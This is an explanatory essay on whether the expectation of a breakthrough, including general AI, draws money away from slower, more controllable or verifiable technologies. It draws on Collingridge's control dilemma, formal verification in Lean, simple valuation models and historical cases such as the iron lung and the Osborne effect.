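# Do expected breakthroughs take money from slower, more controllable technologies?

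## What is the claim, and what would count as a case of it?

A laboratory studies the safety of a type of reactor used in dozens of power stations. Its funder cuts the budget because it expects a better type to be ready in fifteen years and make the old one obsolete. Fifteen years later, the better type is not ready, the old reactors are still running, and the safety work is unfinished.

The picture is simplified, but it resembles a common account of the breeder reactor, and people tell similar stories about rockets, malaria control, cars, chip-making, translation and driving. We can call what the funder did "early defunding", which means withdrawing money from an intermediate technology because the funder expects a breakthrough, before that breakthrough has delivered. An expected breakthrough is a technology that nobody has delivered yet but decision-makers believe will dominate its field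 once it arrives. An intermediate technology is an alternative, available or nearly so, that would be useful until the breakthrough arrives, and perhaps after. Both terms describe funders' plans, so a technology can be called "intermediate" even if the breakthrough never comes and it turns out to be the only one available.

The historical claim is that funders in several fields have moved money away from slower, more controllable technologies because they expected a breakthrough, and that while people waited, they went without something that would have repaid its cost. The AI claim is that the expectation of general AI is now drawing money, researchers and computing power away from narrower systems whose behaviour people can check. One such system is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he wanted more systems like it.

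AI differs somewhat from the historical cases, which mostly involve budget cuts. Total spending on AI has grown so fast that a narrower programme may keep all its funding and still lose its best researchers or its computing time to work on general models. This isn't strictly defunding, but it does draw resources away. It is also harder to prove than a budget cut, because one has to estimate what the programme would have received otherwise.

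A general version of the complaint predates the current AI boom. In *The Breakthrough Bias*, the innovation scholar Hargadon describes how companies, policymakers and the public prefer bold leaps to improvements in what already works. He thinks this is foolish because the leap may take longer than anyone planned for, and because the improvements may themselves turn out to be the breakthrough. The steam engine, for example, was almost a century old when James Watt began making it more efficient. Hargadon's main evidence on energy is a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report, which found that adopting existing efficiency technologies faster could offset all the expected growth in electricity demand through 2030.

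That is evidence of a neglected opportunity, but the essay contains no case of anyone cutting a budget because of a forecast. Sceptics, like enthusiasts, are often wrong about when a breakthrough will arrive. Hargadon expected solar power to contribute little for several decades, and it has since grown far faster than he forecast.

### General AI, narrow AI and formal verification

General AI is AI meant to do most intellectual tasks, and the term here includes the general-purpose models that companies build towards that end. The usual abbreviation is AGI, for artificial general intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and uses "general-purpose AI" for existing systems that can do a variety of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks,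 Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, long-term memory and vision, and makes each worth a tenth of the score, so that strength in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory.

Under either definition, the date AGI arrives is a poor guide to when a particular field gets the breakthrough it was waiting for. Translation has its breakthrough once a general model translates better than any translation program, whatever the model's score on memory. Parts of mathematics already have theirs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported in May that a forthcoming general-purpose OpenAI model had solved an open problem in geometry. So in the AI cases we have to check, for each field, whether the breakthrough had already come when the money moved.

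Narrow AI is AI built for one task or one domain, such as playing chess, ranking search results or identifying species from photographs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also classes self-driving cars as narrow and therefore excludes them from its scope. The boundary is not sharp. AlphaFold is a standard example of narrow AI, yet Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because users can adapt models like it to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Under the definition used here, AlphaFold 3 is narrow. Estimates of spending on narrow and general-purpose AI will depend on how such systems are classified.

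Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program, a design or an argument meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what it should do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. A tester might try the program on a thousand lists, whereas formal verification requires a proof that the specification holds for every possible list. A separate piece of software then checks each step of the proof.

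The best-known software of this kind in mathematics is Lean, which dates from 2013. It addresses what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck": mathematicians build on far more results than any of them could check personally. In *Lean* (2026), the software's creator, de Moura, points to its small trusted kernel, which checks proofs, and to users' ability to export a proof and run it through an independent checker. A reader therefore does not have to trust the person or program that found the proof.

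A reader still has to check which statement a proof proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, many with Lean code attached. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, about 38 of 290 such files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany, though OpenAI never claimed that they did. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, which is some evidence for checking proofs in Lean, but three is a small number.

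The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel and got past a week-old version of the main independent checker through an unrelated bug there. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after that.

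Verifying a system that acts in the world takes more than verifying a theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within the model. If the model leaves out something that matters, the guarantee does not cover it. Similarly, according to *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), a certificate proves that an action satisfied the encoded rule, but not that the rule captures what safety or the law requires.

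A system is verifiable, as the term is used here, if people can check its outputs or behaviour against a stated specification by a method independent of the system. Formal proof is one such method, but experiments can also work. For example, a laboratory can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape by measuring the actual shape.

### What Collingridge meant by control

The idea of a controllable technology comes largely from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge began from the dilemma that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908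 it would have been easy to alter the car's design and use, but impossible to foresee the smog.

Collingridge advised responding to the dilemma by choosing technologies that are forgiving of mistakes. Many people try to forecast better instead, which he thought hopeless. In his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and when the mistake does little damage beyond what people can quickly and cheaply undo. This means that people must find errors early, respond soon after they occur, correct them at low cost, and be free to change course. Collingridge called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost".

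A made-up example shows how much detection time and repair costs matter. Suppose a fault costs users 10 million dollars a year for as long as it lasts. If they notice and repair it after one year, for 5 million, the mistake costs 15 million in total. If the same fault takes eight years to show and the repair means replacing equipment worth 200 million, the mistake costs 280 million.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) distinguishes corrigibility from controllability, which many of Collingridge's readers fail to do. Corrigibility is how easily people can correct a specific error, while controllability is the broader matter of how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can redirect the whole course of a technology. For example, a carmaker can recall a faulty brake even if no one can redesign the cities that depend on cars. This report uses "controllable"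 to cover both, so people must be able to find a technology's errors early and correct them cheaply, and also to change the technology or withdraw it.

Croy raises the serious objection that control costs money, and how much a developer should buy depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know at the start. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money was wasted. A less flexible route may also be more reasonable when the problem is urgent, and Croy mentions the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy recommends only that some of the options under development be easy to correct.

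The objection is sound, so the historical claim cannot rest on controllability alone. Even if an abandoned technology was the more controllable option, there may not have been good reason to keep funding it.

### Controllable, narrow, slow and verifiable

The properties these four words describe often occur together. A chess program, for example, is narrow, its moves are easy to check, and its owner can switch it off. But each property can occur without the others, and people who defend intermediate technologies often treat the four words as if they described one thing.

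Slow technologies are often hard to control. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and he applied these criteria to nuclear power and large irrigation schemes. The owners of a power station that takes ten years to build have very little chance to change their plans, despite having plenty of time to think. By contrast, Lean's developers could repair its kernel in an hour because software is quick to change.

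A self-driving car is narrow but difficult to verify, because nobody has written a complete specification of safe driving. A spam filter is not strictly verifiable, because spam has no exact definition, but it is easy to control, since users see the errors in their inbox and can turn the filter off. A chip can be verifiable, in that its manufacturer can prove it meets its specification, but if the specification turns out to be wrong after a million chips have been sold, the recall will be ruinous.

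In the AI form of the claim, the most important distinction is between "narrow" and "verifiable". According to Axios, AxiomProver, a specialised system, writes its proofs in Lean, and a separate program checks every step. But a general model's work can be checked in a similar way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, a general-purpose model, formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Whether people can check a result depends on the result and the checker, and hardly at all on what else the system can do. When money moves from narrow to general AI, it may also be moving away from verifiable AI, but that needs separate evidence.

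### The test

A story about early defunding counts as a case if it meets four conditions:

1. A live alternative existed.
2. Funders cut its money before the breakthrough delivered.
3. The people who cut it gave the expectation as a reason.
4. The alternative would have been worth its cost in the interval.

"Live" means that the alternative was in use or that its builders could show it working. "Delivered" means that the breakthrough was doing the job for its intended users at a price they could afford, so a successful demonstration alone does not count.

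The best evidence of the reason given for a funding decision is what officials or managers wrote at the time, in budget requests, memos and minutes. Memoirs are weaker evidence, particularly those by people who lost the argument over the budget.

Whether the alternative was worth its cost is usually the hardest condition to settle, because the answer depends on something that did not happen. The condition concerns loss, whether or not anyone was to blame. A funder may have had good reason to expect the breakthrough in five years, waited twenty, and caused a large loss through bad luck.

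Even a stated expectation may not be the real reason, and four other explanations can produce the same cut.

The slower technology may have lost funding because it was worse. The test is whether the funder would have dropped it even if no breakthrough had been expected. In AI, "worse" often means less profitable at the time. A company that moves engineers to a general model because the model is selling well could make that decision without any view about the future.

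The older programme may have been cut because money was short overall. A general shortage should also reduce the breakthrough's budget, so if that budget grew in the same year, expectations of the breakthrough are a more likely cause of the cut.

A company may abandon a product it still believes in because a rival is taking its customers. Public agencies and monopolies face less of this pressure, so if they made the same cut, competition is a less likely explanation. But competition and the expectation of a breakthrough are sometimes hard to separate. Collingridge observed, in Genus and Stirling's summary, that once everyone imagines the same future, competitors race to perfect that one technology and stop exploring others. A company in such a race fears its rival largely because it shares the rival's forecast.

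Finally, a manager may have preferred the new technology for its elegance or the prestige of running it, and used the forecast to justify the choice. Delays help to show whether the manager was acting on preference or on the forecast. Someone who cut the old programme because the new technology was five years away has a reason to restore some of the money when the forecast changes to fifteen years. If the date keeps slipping and the manager never reconsiders, preference becomes the better explanation, unless the old programme's staff have left by then and there is no programme left to fund.

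## Why would anyone stop funding a technology because a better one is expected?

A company that develops a technology expects to recover its money over the years that people use it. If a better technology is on the way, there will be fewer of those years, and the project may no longer be worth its cost. A careful company can reach this conclusion with a short formula, which also helps to explain why slow projects tend to lose their funding first.

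### The value of a technology with a successor on the way

Suppose an intermediate technology earns its owner b pounds a year until the breakthrough arrives, and nothing afterwards. The arrival rate, λ, is the chance per year of the breakthrough, so the expected wait is 1/λ years. At an arrival rate of 20%, the expected wait is five years. The owner discounts future income at a rate r, since money next year is worth less than money now.

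Income in t years' time counts only if the breakthrough has not arrived by then. The chance of that is exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function, and discounting shrinks the income by a further factor of exp(−rt). Multiplying b by both factors and adding up over all future years gives the technology's value to its owner:

V = b / (r + λ)

Because the yearly chance of replacement, λ, is added to the discount rate, r, a 2% chance lowers the present value of a technology's future returns as much as a two-percentage-point rise in the discount rate.

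A project that costs £30m and would earn £10m a year is worth £200m at a 5% discount rate if its owner expects no breakthrough. If the breakthrough's arrival rate is 2% a year, an expected wait of fifty years, the project is worth £143m. At 20% it is worth £40m, four-fifths less than with no breakthrough expected, but the owner still goes ahead because that is more than the £30m cost.

So far the technology has been ready on the first day. If development takes T years, the owner earns nothing in the meantime, and nothing ever if the breakthrough comes first:

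V = b · exp(−(r + λ)T) / (r + λ)

If the project takes three years to develop and the breakthrough's arrival rate is 20% a year, the project is worth only about £19m, so the owner drops it. There is a 45% chance that the breakthrough arrives before the work is finished. The project breaks even at an arrival rate of about 14% a year, which means an expected wait of about seven years. With no development time, the owner would have gone ahead unless the expected wait was under three and a half years.

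| Arrival rate | Expected wait | Value if ready now | Value after 3 years' development | Value after 10 years' development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no breakthrough | £200m | £172m | £121m |
| 2% | 50 years | £143m | £116m | £71m |
| 10% | 10 years | £67m | £43m | £15m |
| 20% | 5 years | £40m | £19m | £3m |

An expected breakthrough hurts slow projects most. The owner of the ten-year project should drop it if the expected wait is shorter than about sixteen and a half years. This is a problem for the historical claim, because Collingridge lists long lead times as a sign of an inflexible technology, so the projects hurt most will often be the ones that are hard to control. But safety research and careful checking can also take years, and they suffer for the same reason.

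Patient funders also react more strongly to a distant breakthrough than impatient ones. An investor who discounts at 15% a year gives little weight to distant income, so a 2% arrival rate takes only 12% off the value of a technology that is ready now. At a discount rate of 5% the loss is 29%, and at 2% it is half. A forecast may therefore discourage a government agency that takes the long view more than a company that wants its money back quickly.

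In practice, planners often expect the breakthrough by a particular date, such as "ready in five years", which reduces the value of slow work even more than the formula does. If the breakthrough will certainly arrive in year five, a project that needs six years is worth nothing. The formula allows for the breakthrough being late, but it also assumes that λ never changes, so after ten years without a breakthrough the expected wait is as long as it was at the start. By then, a funder who had believed in an arrival rate of 20% a year should have doubts, because the chance of waiting that long was only about 14%.

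In the calculation, λ is the arrival rate the funder expects. If the true rate is 2% but the funder believes it is 20%, a three-year project worth £116m appears to be worth £19m, and the funder cancels it. V counts only the owner's earnings, so the calculation doesn't show whether cancelling is good for society.

### When future research discourages present research

The number of people working on a breakthrough depends on what they expect to earn from it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built this into a theory of growth in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992). They assume that whoever makes an innovation has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces it. Skilled workers can do research or manufacturing, and the next innovation tends to arrive sooner when more of them do research. The first formula above gives the value of an innovation as its yearly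 profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the arrival rate of its successor.

In their model, people do less research now if they expect more research after the next innovation. That later research shortens the time the next innovator will hold the market, and it reduces the innovator's profit by raising the wages of skilled workers. In an extreme case, the economy stops growing because everyone expects so much research after the next innovation that nobody finds it worthwhile to make that innovation.

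The model has a single sequence of innovations, each replacing the last, so it cannot describe a funder choosing between two lines of research. But it suggests that funders should discount the breakthrough as well, because something will eventually replace that too. It would be inconsistent with the model to assume that the intermediate technology will be useful for ten years and the breakthrough indefinitely.

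Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) models two lines of research. Consumers currently want the products of one line, but at some unknown time they will switch to the other, which Acemoglu calls the alternative. Within each line, every improvement builds on the one before and displaces it. A researcher who improves the alternative early, for example by making a better battery when hardly anyone wants an electric car, earns nothing until consumers switch. By then somebody else has probably used that work, without paying for it, to build a still better battery and take the market. In Acemoglu's model, the market therefore puts too little into the alternative, and a planner who spread research more widely would achieve faster growth. Researchers who follow their own interests instead of the highest profit partly correct the problem.

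Acemoglu's result supports only part of the complaint about early defunding. It explains why a technology gets too little money if its successors will overtake it before anyone can sell it, which may be true of a slow intermediate technology. But the market in this model favours whatever sells today, so an intermediate technology that already has customers would do well and the distant breakthrough would be short of money. To explain why funders abandon something people already use, we need a sponsor who does not depend on current sales, or customers who stop buying.

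### Buyers who wait

Customers can also have reason to delay buying a technology if they expect a better one soon. Suppose a firm can buy a machine today for £1m that will save it £150,000 a year, but expects a machine that saves twice as much to be available at the same price in two years. If the firm buys now and replaces the machine in two years, it will have paid £1m for £300,000 of savings, so it does better to wait. If the better machine is ten years away, the firm does better to buy now and replace the machine later.

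The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1983, first published in 1976) that firms may delay adopting a technology because they expect a better one. He thought economists had neglected these expectations when trying to explain why firms take up new technologies so slowly. A delay that looks irrational to someone who assumes the technology will stay as it is can be sensible given what the buyer expects. British shipowners between the wars, for example, put off replacing expensive old engines because steam engines, turbines and diesels were all improving quickly. A government that pays for faster innovation in machinery may therefore slow down purchases of machinery, because buyers become more afraid of owning something obsolete.

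There is some evidence that firms behave this way. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) modelled the decisions of firms that expect the best current technology to improve, tested the model's predictions, and found support for Rosenberg. *Expectations, Network Effects and Timing of Technology Adoption* (Corrocher and Fontana) studied when small and medium-sized Italian firms installed Fast Ethernet, a standard for office networks, and found that expectations about prices generally delayed the purchase. Both studies are about firms buying equipment, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agency decides what research to fund.

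The distance matters less if the funder depends on those buyers. In the example above, a three-year project facing a 10% arrival rate is worth £43m, well above its cost. But suppose customers share the forecast and buy less while they wait, cutting yearly earnings from £10m to £6m. The project's value then falls to about £26m, which is too little to justify its cost. The forecast lowers the value twice, first through the funder's own allowance for the breakthrough and again through lost sales.

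Business writers call the buyers' version the Osborne effect, in which customers stop buying a company's current product because it announced the next one too early. The name comes from Osborne Computer Corporation, which began selling an early portable computer, the Osborne 1, in 1981. In the usual story, the founder, Adam Osborne, promoted a better model in early 1983 before it was on sale. Dealers cancelled their orders for the Osborne 1, the company ran short of cash, and it was bankrupt by September.

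Writers disputed this story in June 2005, after Apple announced that it would change the processors in its computers a year later. According to Techdirt's *The Osborne Effect Is A Myth?* (2005), the technology columnist Robert Cringely argued that a cheaper competitor with a much bigger screen, the Kaypro, had ruined the company. Four days later, The Register withdrew its own use of the story in *No Osborne Effect at Osborne* (2005). Its source, a repairman named Charles Eicher who drew on Osborne's memoir, said that the new model was already shipping and selling well. By his account, managers ruined the company by spending about $2m to turn $150,000 worth of leftover circuit boards into complete machines of the old type.

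The two corrections differ on how well the new model sold. Cringely's informant, a former employee, believed that its monthly sales were less than a tenth of the old one's, while Eicher said that it was doing well. Neither correction shows that the dealers kept their orders, and in March 1984 the magazine *Creative Computing* quoted Osborne himself as saying that all of them had cancelled. When a reader of Techdirt's *Apple Shrugging Off The Osborne Effect?* (2005) insisted that the effect did not exist, one of the site's writers replied that others had found problems with the debunking too.

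The announcement probably did reduce Osborne's orders, but the bankruptcy probably had other causes, including a better rival, so the company is a weak example of the effect named after it. Nokia is a more recent example. In 2011 its chief executive described the company's position as a "burning platform" and announced a move to Microsoft's phone software, although Nokia's existing smartphones were still profitable and their replacements were months away. Sales of the old phones then collapsed, but they had already been losing ground to the iPhone and Android phones. Competition could therefore be the real cause of both companies' decline.

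### Sponsors, staff and promises

A forecast can also draw money away without affecting anyone's expected sales, especially when a project has few potential funders. Suppose ten independent funders each have an 80% chance of being too optimistic about the breakthrough to pay for a project. The chance that all ten refuse is about 11%, because the project needs only one funder who is sceptical of the breakthrough. With a single funder, the chance of refusal is 80%, and it is nearly as high with ten funders who all rely on the same forecast.

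A sponsor that funds both technologies also has to fit them into one budget. If it won support for the breakthrough by promising that the old programme would no longer be necessary, it will seem to doubt that promise if it keeps paying for the old programme. Public agencies are often in this position, and there may be nobody else to fund the programmes they drop.

Staff may leave a programme before its funding is cut. Students who choose a field spend years acquiring skills that should last for decades, so the arithmetic for slow projects also applies to careers. If good students choose the field they expect to last, the older programme becomes more expensive to run. If departures raise the cost of the three-year project from £30m to £45m, the arrival rate at which the funder gives up falls from about 14% to about 9%. A funder who expects a rate between the two would now stop, even though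 the breakthrough is no more likely than before. Someone who looks only at the final budget decision will see an expensive programme with a weak team, and may conclude that its technology was always worse.

Sociologists have studied how people come to feel obliged to pursue a predicted technology. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) follows expectations inside a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, in the growth of membrane technology, and in the international race for high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises become requirements. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, they ask who is falling behind rather than whether to develop it.

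Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle that begins with a vague picture of what might be possible. People who take the picture seriously work out what the technology would have to do, and these functions become requirements. The requirements justify a "protected space", meaning funding and a project whose members can work towards the promise. The project leads to a new round of promises and requirements, but the gap between promise and technology doesn't always narrow.

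Sociologists, including Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, often call such expectations "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains that by describing a future, people get others to act now, for instance by investing, and those actions help bring that future about. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of TS promises*, add that promises make a new technology look necessary, or at least highly desirable, and coordinate the many people who sign up to it. Such coordination can be useful. A railway needs track, trains and stations at roughly the same time, and nobody would build any of them without expecting the others.

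The sociology explains how promising fields attract money better than it explains where the money comes from. A promising field may grow because the total budget has grown. Expectations can also protect established work if its defenders learn to make promises of their own. According to Borup and Konrad, nanotechnology became an umbrella term that came to include research already under way in fields such as chemistry and materials physics. A budget table might therefore show money moving from chemistry to nanotechnology while some of the same chemists continued the same experiments. Money can also leave the promising field. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment in which expectations collapse, more or less suddenly, and may later grow again around nearly the same idea.

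### Substitutes and complements

The calculations so far assume that the intermediate technology earns nothing once the breakthrough arrives. But few technologies lose all their value, and some become more valuable. Borrowing economists' terms, we can call an intermediate technology a substitute if it loses value when the breakthrough arrives, and a complement if it gains value.

To include both in the formula, suppose that the technology earns b a year before the breakthrough and c a year afterwards. If it is ready now, its value is

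V = (b + λc/r) / (r + λ)

If c is zero, this is the formula we started with. If c equals b, the arrival rate cancels out and V is b/r, so the forecast makes no difference. A higher arrival rate lowers the value of the technology when c is smaller than b and raises it when c is larger.

With earnings of £10m a year before the breakthrough and an arrival rate of 20%, the technology was worth £40m if it earned nothing afterwards. If it goes on earning £5m a year, it is worth £120m. If the breakthrough complements it and its earnings rise to £15m a year, it is worth £280m, which is £80m more than if nobody expected a breakthrough. The owner of a complement should therefore want to invest more on hearing that the breakthrough is close.

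A project can still be worth funding if it keeps even a small part of its income after the breakthrough. The three-year project that the owner dropped at a 20% arrival rate was worth about £19m, against a cost of £30m. It would have been worth funding if it had kept earning £0.73m a year after the breakthrough, about 7% of its earlier income. So a funder who cancels a project like this one has to be right both about the date of the breakthrough and that it will take almost the whole market, including the customers who cannot afford it or do not need it.

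There can be enough of those customers to support a business. Lissoni's *Technological Expectations And The Diffusion Of 'Intermediate' Technologies* (2000) describes "midrange" products, which their makers keep behind the best available technology so that users can adopt them more cheaply. Manufacturers of electronic equipment for preparing colour pages for printing searched anxiously for the right compromise between performance and the cost of switching.

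Whether a technology is a substitute or a complement can also depend on its design. Corrocher and Fontana found that backward compatibility encouraged the Italian firms to adopt Fast Ethernet. A firm can move to a standard that works with its existing equipment without replacing everything, and the older equipment keeps some of its value. A proof checker such as Lean needs no special design to benefit from advances in machine mathematics. The more proofs people and machines produce, the more there is for it to check, so a funder who expects machines to become much better at mathematics has a reason to spend more on proof checkers.

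## When is it right to wait, and when is it a mistake?

The American physician Lewis Thomas made a widely cited case for going straight to the breakthrough in his 1971 essay *The Technology of Medicine*. He sorted what doctors do into three levels. The lowest is supportive care for diseases that nobody understands. The middle level is "halfway technology", such as organ transplants and artificial kidneys, which compensates for the damage a disease has done or postpones death. It is often expensive, and hospitals have to keep providing it until somebody works out what causes the disease. The highest level, which includes vaccines and antibiotics, depends on that understanding. Thomas could not think of any important disease for which the cost of care was still a major problem once medicine could fully prevent or cure it. He concluded that anyone who wanted to save money on health care in the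 long run should fund much more basic research.

Polio became the standard example. The virus could paralyse the breathing muscles, and from 1928 doctors kept such patients alive in iron lungs, airtight cylinders that enclosed them up to the neck. A pump lowered the pressure around the chest, which drew air into the lungs. The Salk vaccine of 1955 nearly eliminated the disease in the United States. In his *Response to James H. Maxwell's Essay, "The Iron Lung"* (1986), Thomas explained that researchers had needed decades to learn that there were exactly three types of polio virus and that all three would grow in tissue culture. After that, a vaccine was "a sure thing". He thought the iron lung could never have been a satisfactory answer to polio because it dealt only with the results of the disease.

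This is an argument for skipping the iron lung only if the money would otherwise have gone to virus research and sped it up, and if the machine did little good in the meantime and taught doctors nothing useful for later. The wait would have been long, since the vaccine came 27 years after the first iron lungs.

Maxwell (1986), in *The Iron Lung*, disputed most of this. In the mid-1950s about 5,000 Americans a year had polio that affected their breathing. Doctors in Los Angeles followed 500 such patients for at least two years; 14% died, and 73% were breathing without help within six months. The iron lung worked much less well on its own against bulbar polio, which attacks the base of the brain. Only 7 of the first 20 such patients at one Boston hospital recovered. But the machine was fairly cheap. Maxwell roughly estimated that all respiratory treatment of polio in the United States cost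 $10m a year.

The iron lung competed with research for money to some extent. Local chapters of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the main American polio charity, kept half of what they raised to pay for patients' care and sent the other half to the national organisation for research and promotion. Spending all the money on research might have produced the vaccine sooner, but it might also have reduced donations, since people gave partly because they had read about children in iron lungs.

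Doctors also learned from the iron lung. During a 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, a hospital with one iron lung had up to 70 patients at a time who needed help breathing. Its doctors had medical students pump air into patients' lungs by hand, and the death rate from bulbar polio fell from over 80% to under 25%. Manufacturers then built ventilators that did the same job, and the special polio wards became a model for intensive care units. In most industrial countries, these ventilators replaced the iron lung before the Salk vaccine eradicated polio.

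Thomas conceded that the iron lung had saved lives and led to other advances, though he pointed out that doctors mostly use ventilators for illnesses they still do not understand. He wrote that the iron lung was necessary because there was nothing better, and he had never proposed withdrawing it. His argument is stronger against the artificial heart, which worried him most, because that interim treatment could cost enough to take money away from research.

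### A computation worth postponing

Waiting makes the most sense when nobody suffers in the meantime. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out such a case, partly as a joke, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They asked when a research team should put off a long calculation. They assumed that the team can buy only one computer, and that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law.

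Suppose the job would take N months on a computer bought today. If the team waits w months, it can buy a computer that is 2^(w/18) times as fast. The number of months from now until the job is finished is then

F = w + N · 2^(−w/18)

Each month of waiting delays the start by one month. It also shortens the calculation, at first by (ln 2)/18 of its length, or about 3.85%. Waiting therefore saves time if 3.85% of the calculation's length is more than one month, so the calculation must take longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A team with a longer job should wait until it would take 26 months on the best computer the team can afford, and then start.

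A team whose job would take ten years if started now can finish in five and a half years by waiting 40 months and then computing for 26. If the job would take 41 months, the team should wait a year, but it saves only about three months.

The result holds only if nothing is lost by waiting. The team with the ten-year job cannot use a partial answer, so it loses nothing by doing no work for the first 40 months. If the job produced useful results every month, a team that started at once would have a third of them by then, and the team that waited would not catch up until month 51. An iron lung is like the second kind of job, because a patient who cannot breathe this month gains nothing from a better treatment in ten years.

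Waiting also makes sense only if progress will continue without the team's money. One group of astronomers can safely assume it will, but if every customer waited, chipmakers would have no income to develop the next generation of chips. In solar power, *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that research and development accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. The paper accepts that larger factories and production experience were also important, and those depend on people buying panels while they are still expensive.

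Finally, the team has to be right about the rate of progress. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for waiting but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving on the day the team with the ten-year computation started waiting, it would finish 40 months later than if it had started at once.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The three-year project in the earlier example costs £30m and earns £10m a year until the breakthrough. A funder who assumes an arrival rate of 20% a year values the project at £19m and refuses to fund it. If the true rate is 5%, the expected wait is twenty years and the project is worth £74m, so the funder has given up a gain of £44m.

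The opposite mistake costs less. A funder who believes the rate is 5% when it is 20% spends £30m on something worth £19m, and loses £11m. A funder unsure which rate is right should therefore refuse only if the 20% rate is more than about 80% likely. That threshold depends on the project's price. If the project cost £60m, wrongly refusing it would forgo £14m and wrongly funding it would lose £41m, so the funder should be much more willing to wait.

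Averaging the two forecasts before doing the calculation is also a mistake. If both rates are equally likely, the project is worth £46m, the average of its values at the two rates. At the average rate of 12.5%, the formula gives only £34m, because it leaves out most of the value from the long period of use that a slow breakthrough would allow.

The project is worth more if part of its yearly benefit survives the breakthrough. With s as the surviving share, the value is

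V = s · (b/r) · exp(−rT) + (1 − s) · b · exp(−(r + λ)T) / (r + λ)

The first term is the benefit that continues whether or not the breakthrough arrives, and the second is the benefit that ends when it does. If a quarter of the benefit survives the breakthrough, the first term is £43m and the second is £14m at an arrival rate of 20%. The project is then worth about £57m, compared with £19m if none of the benefit survives, so the funder should go ahead.

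| Share that survives | Value at λ = 5% | Value at λ = 20% | Value at λ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | £74m | £19m | £3m |
| 10% | £84m | £34m | £20m |
| 25% | £99m | £57m | £46m |
| 50% | £123m | £96m | £88m |

The first term does not depend on the arrival rate. If the surviving share is above about 17%, that term alone covers the £30m cost, so the project is worth funding even if the breakthrough comes next year. The funder can then focus on what people would still use the older technology for, rather than on when the breakthrough will arrive.

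The slower technology can still serve as a fallback. Suppose the new technology fails badly once every ten years on average, and each failure would cost £25m without a backup. Before maintenance costs, a backup that prevents this loss is worth £2.5m a year, a quarter of what the project earned previously, even though people rarely use it. The slower technology can also provide an independent check on the new one's results. This is worth most when the two make different mistakes, because if both were built from the same faulty data, their agreement would prove little.

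The older technology may also remain useful for a long time. Electric power was available to American factories from the 1880s, but only a quarter of them used it in 1910, according to Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Owners did not want to scrap plants that still worked. Sometimes the old technology even improves when a new one threatens it. Builders of wooden sailing ships made some of their greatest advances between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and cut crews by two-thirds. Rosenberg acknowledges that the timing could be a coincidence.

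A funder who knows all this can still refuse to fund a backup, because the remaining benefit may go to someone else. Users seldom pay a backup's developer for the years in which nothing went wrong, even when the backup spares them a disaster.

### How accurate are forecasts of arrival dates?

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for studies that systematically scored large collections of long-range forecasts. The search found only a few, all with serious limitations.

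The grant-maker then paid for a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which scored 435 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and covered subjects including technology, energy, population and the economy. A forecast counted as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The forecasts did better than uninformed guesses, and those based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early.

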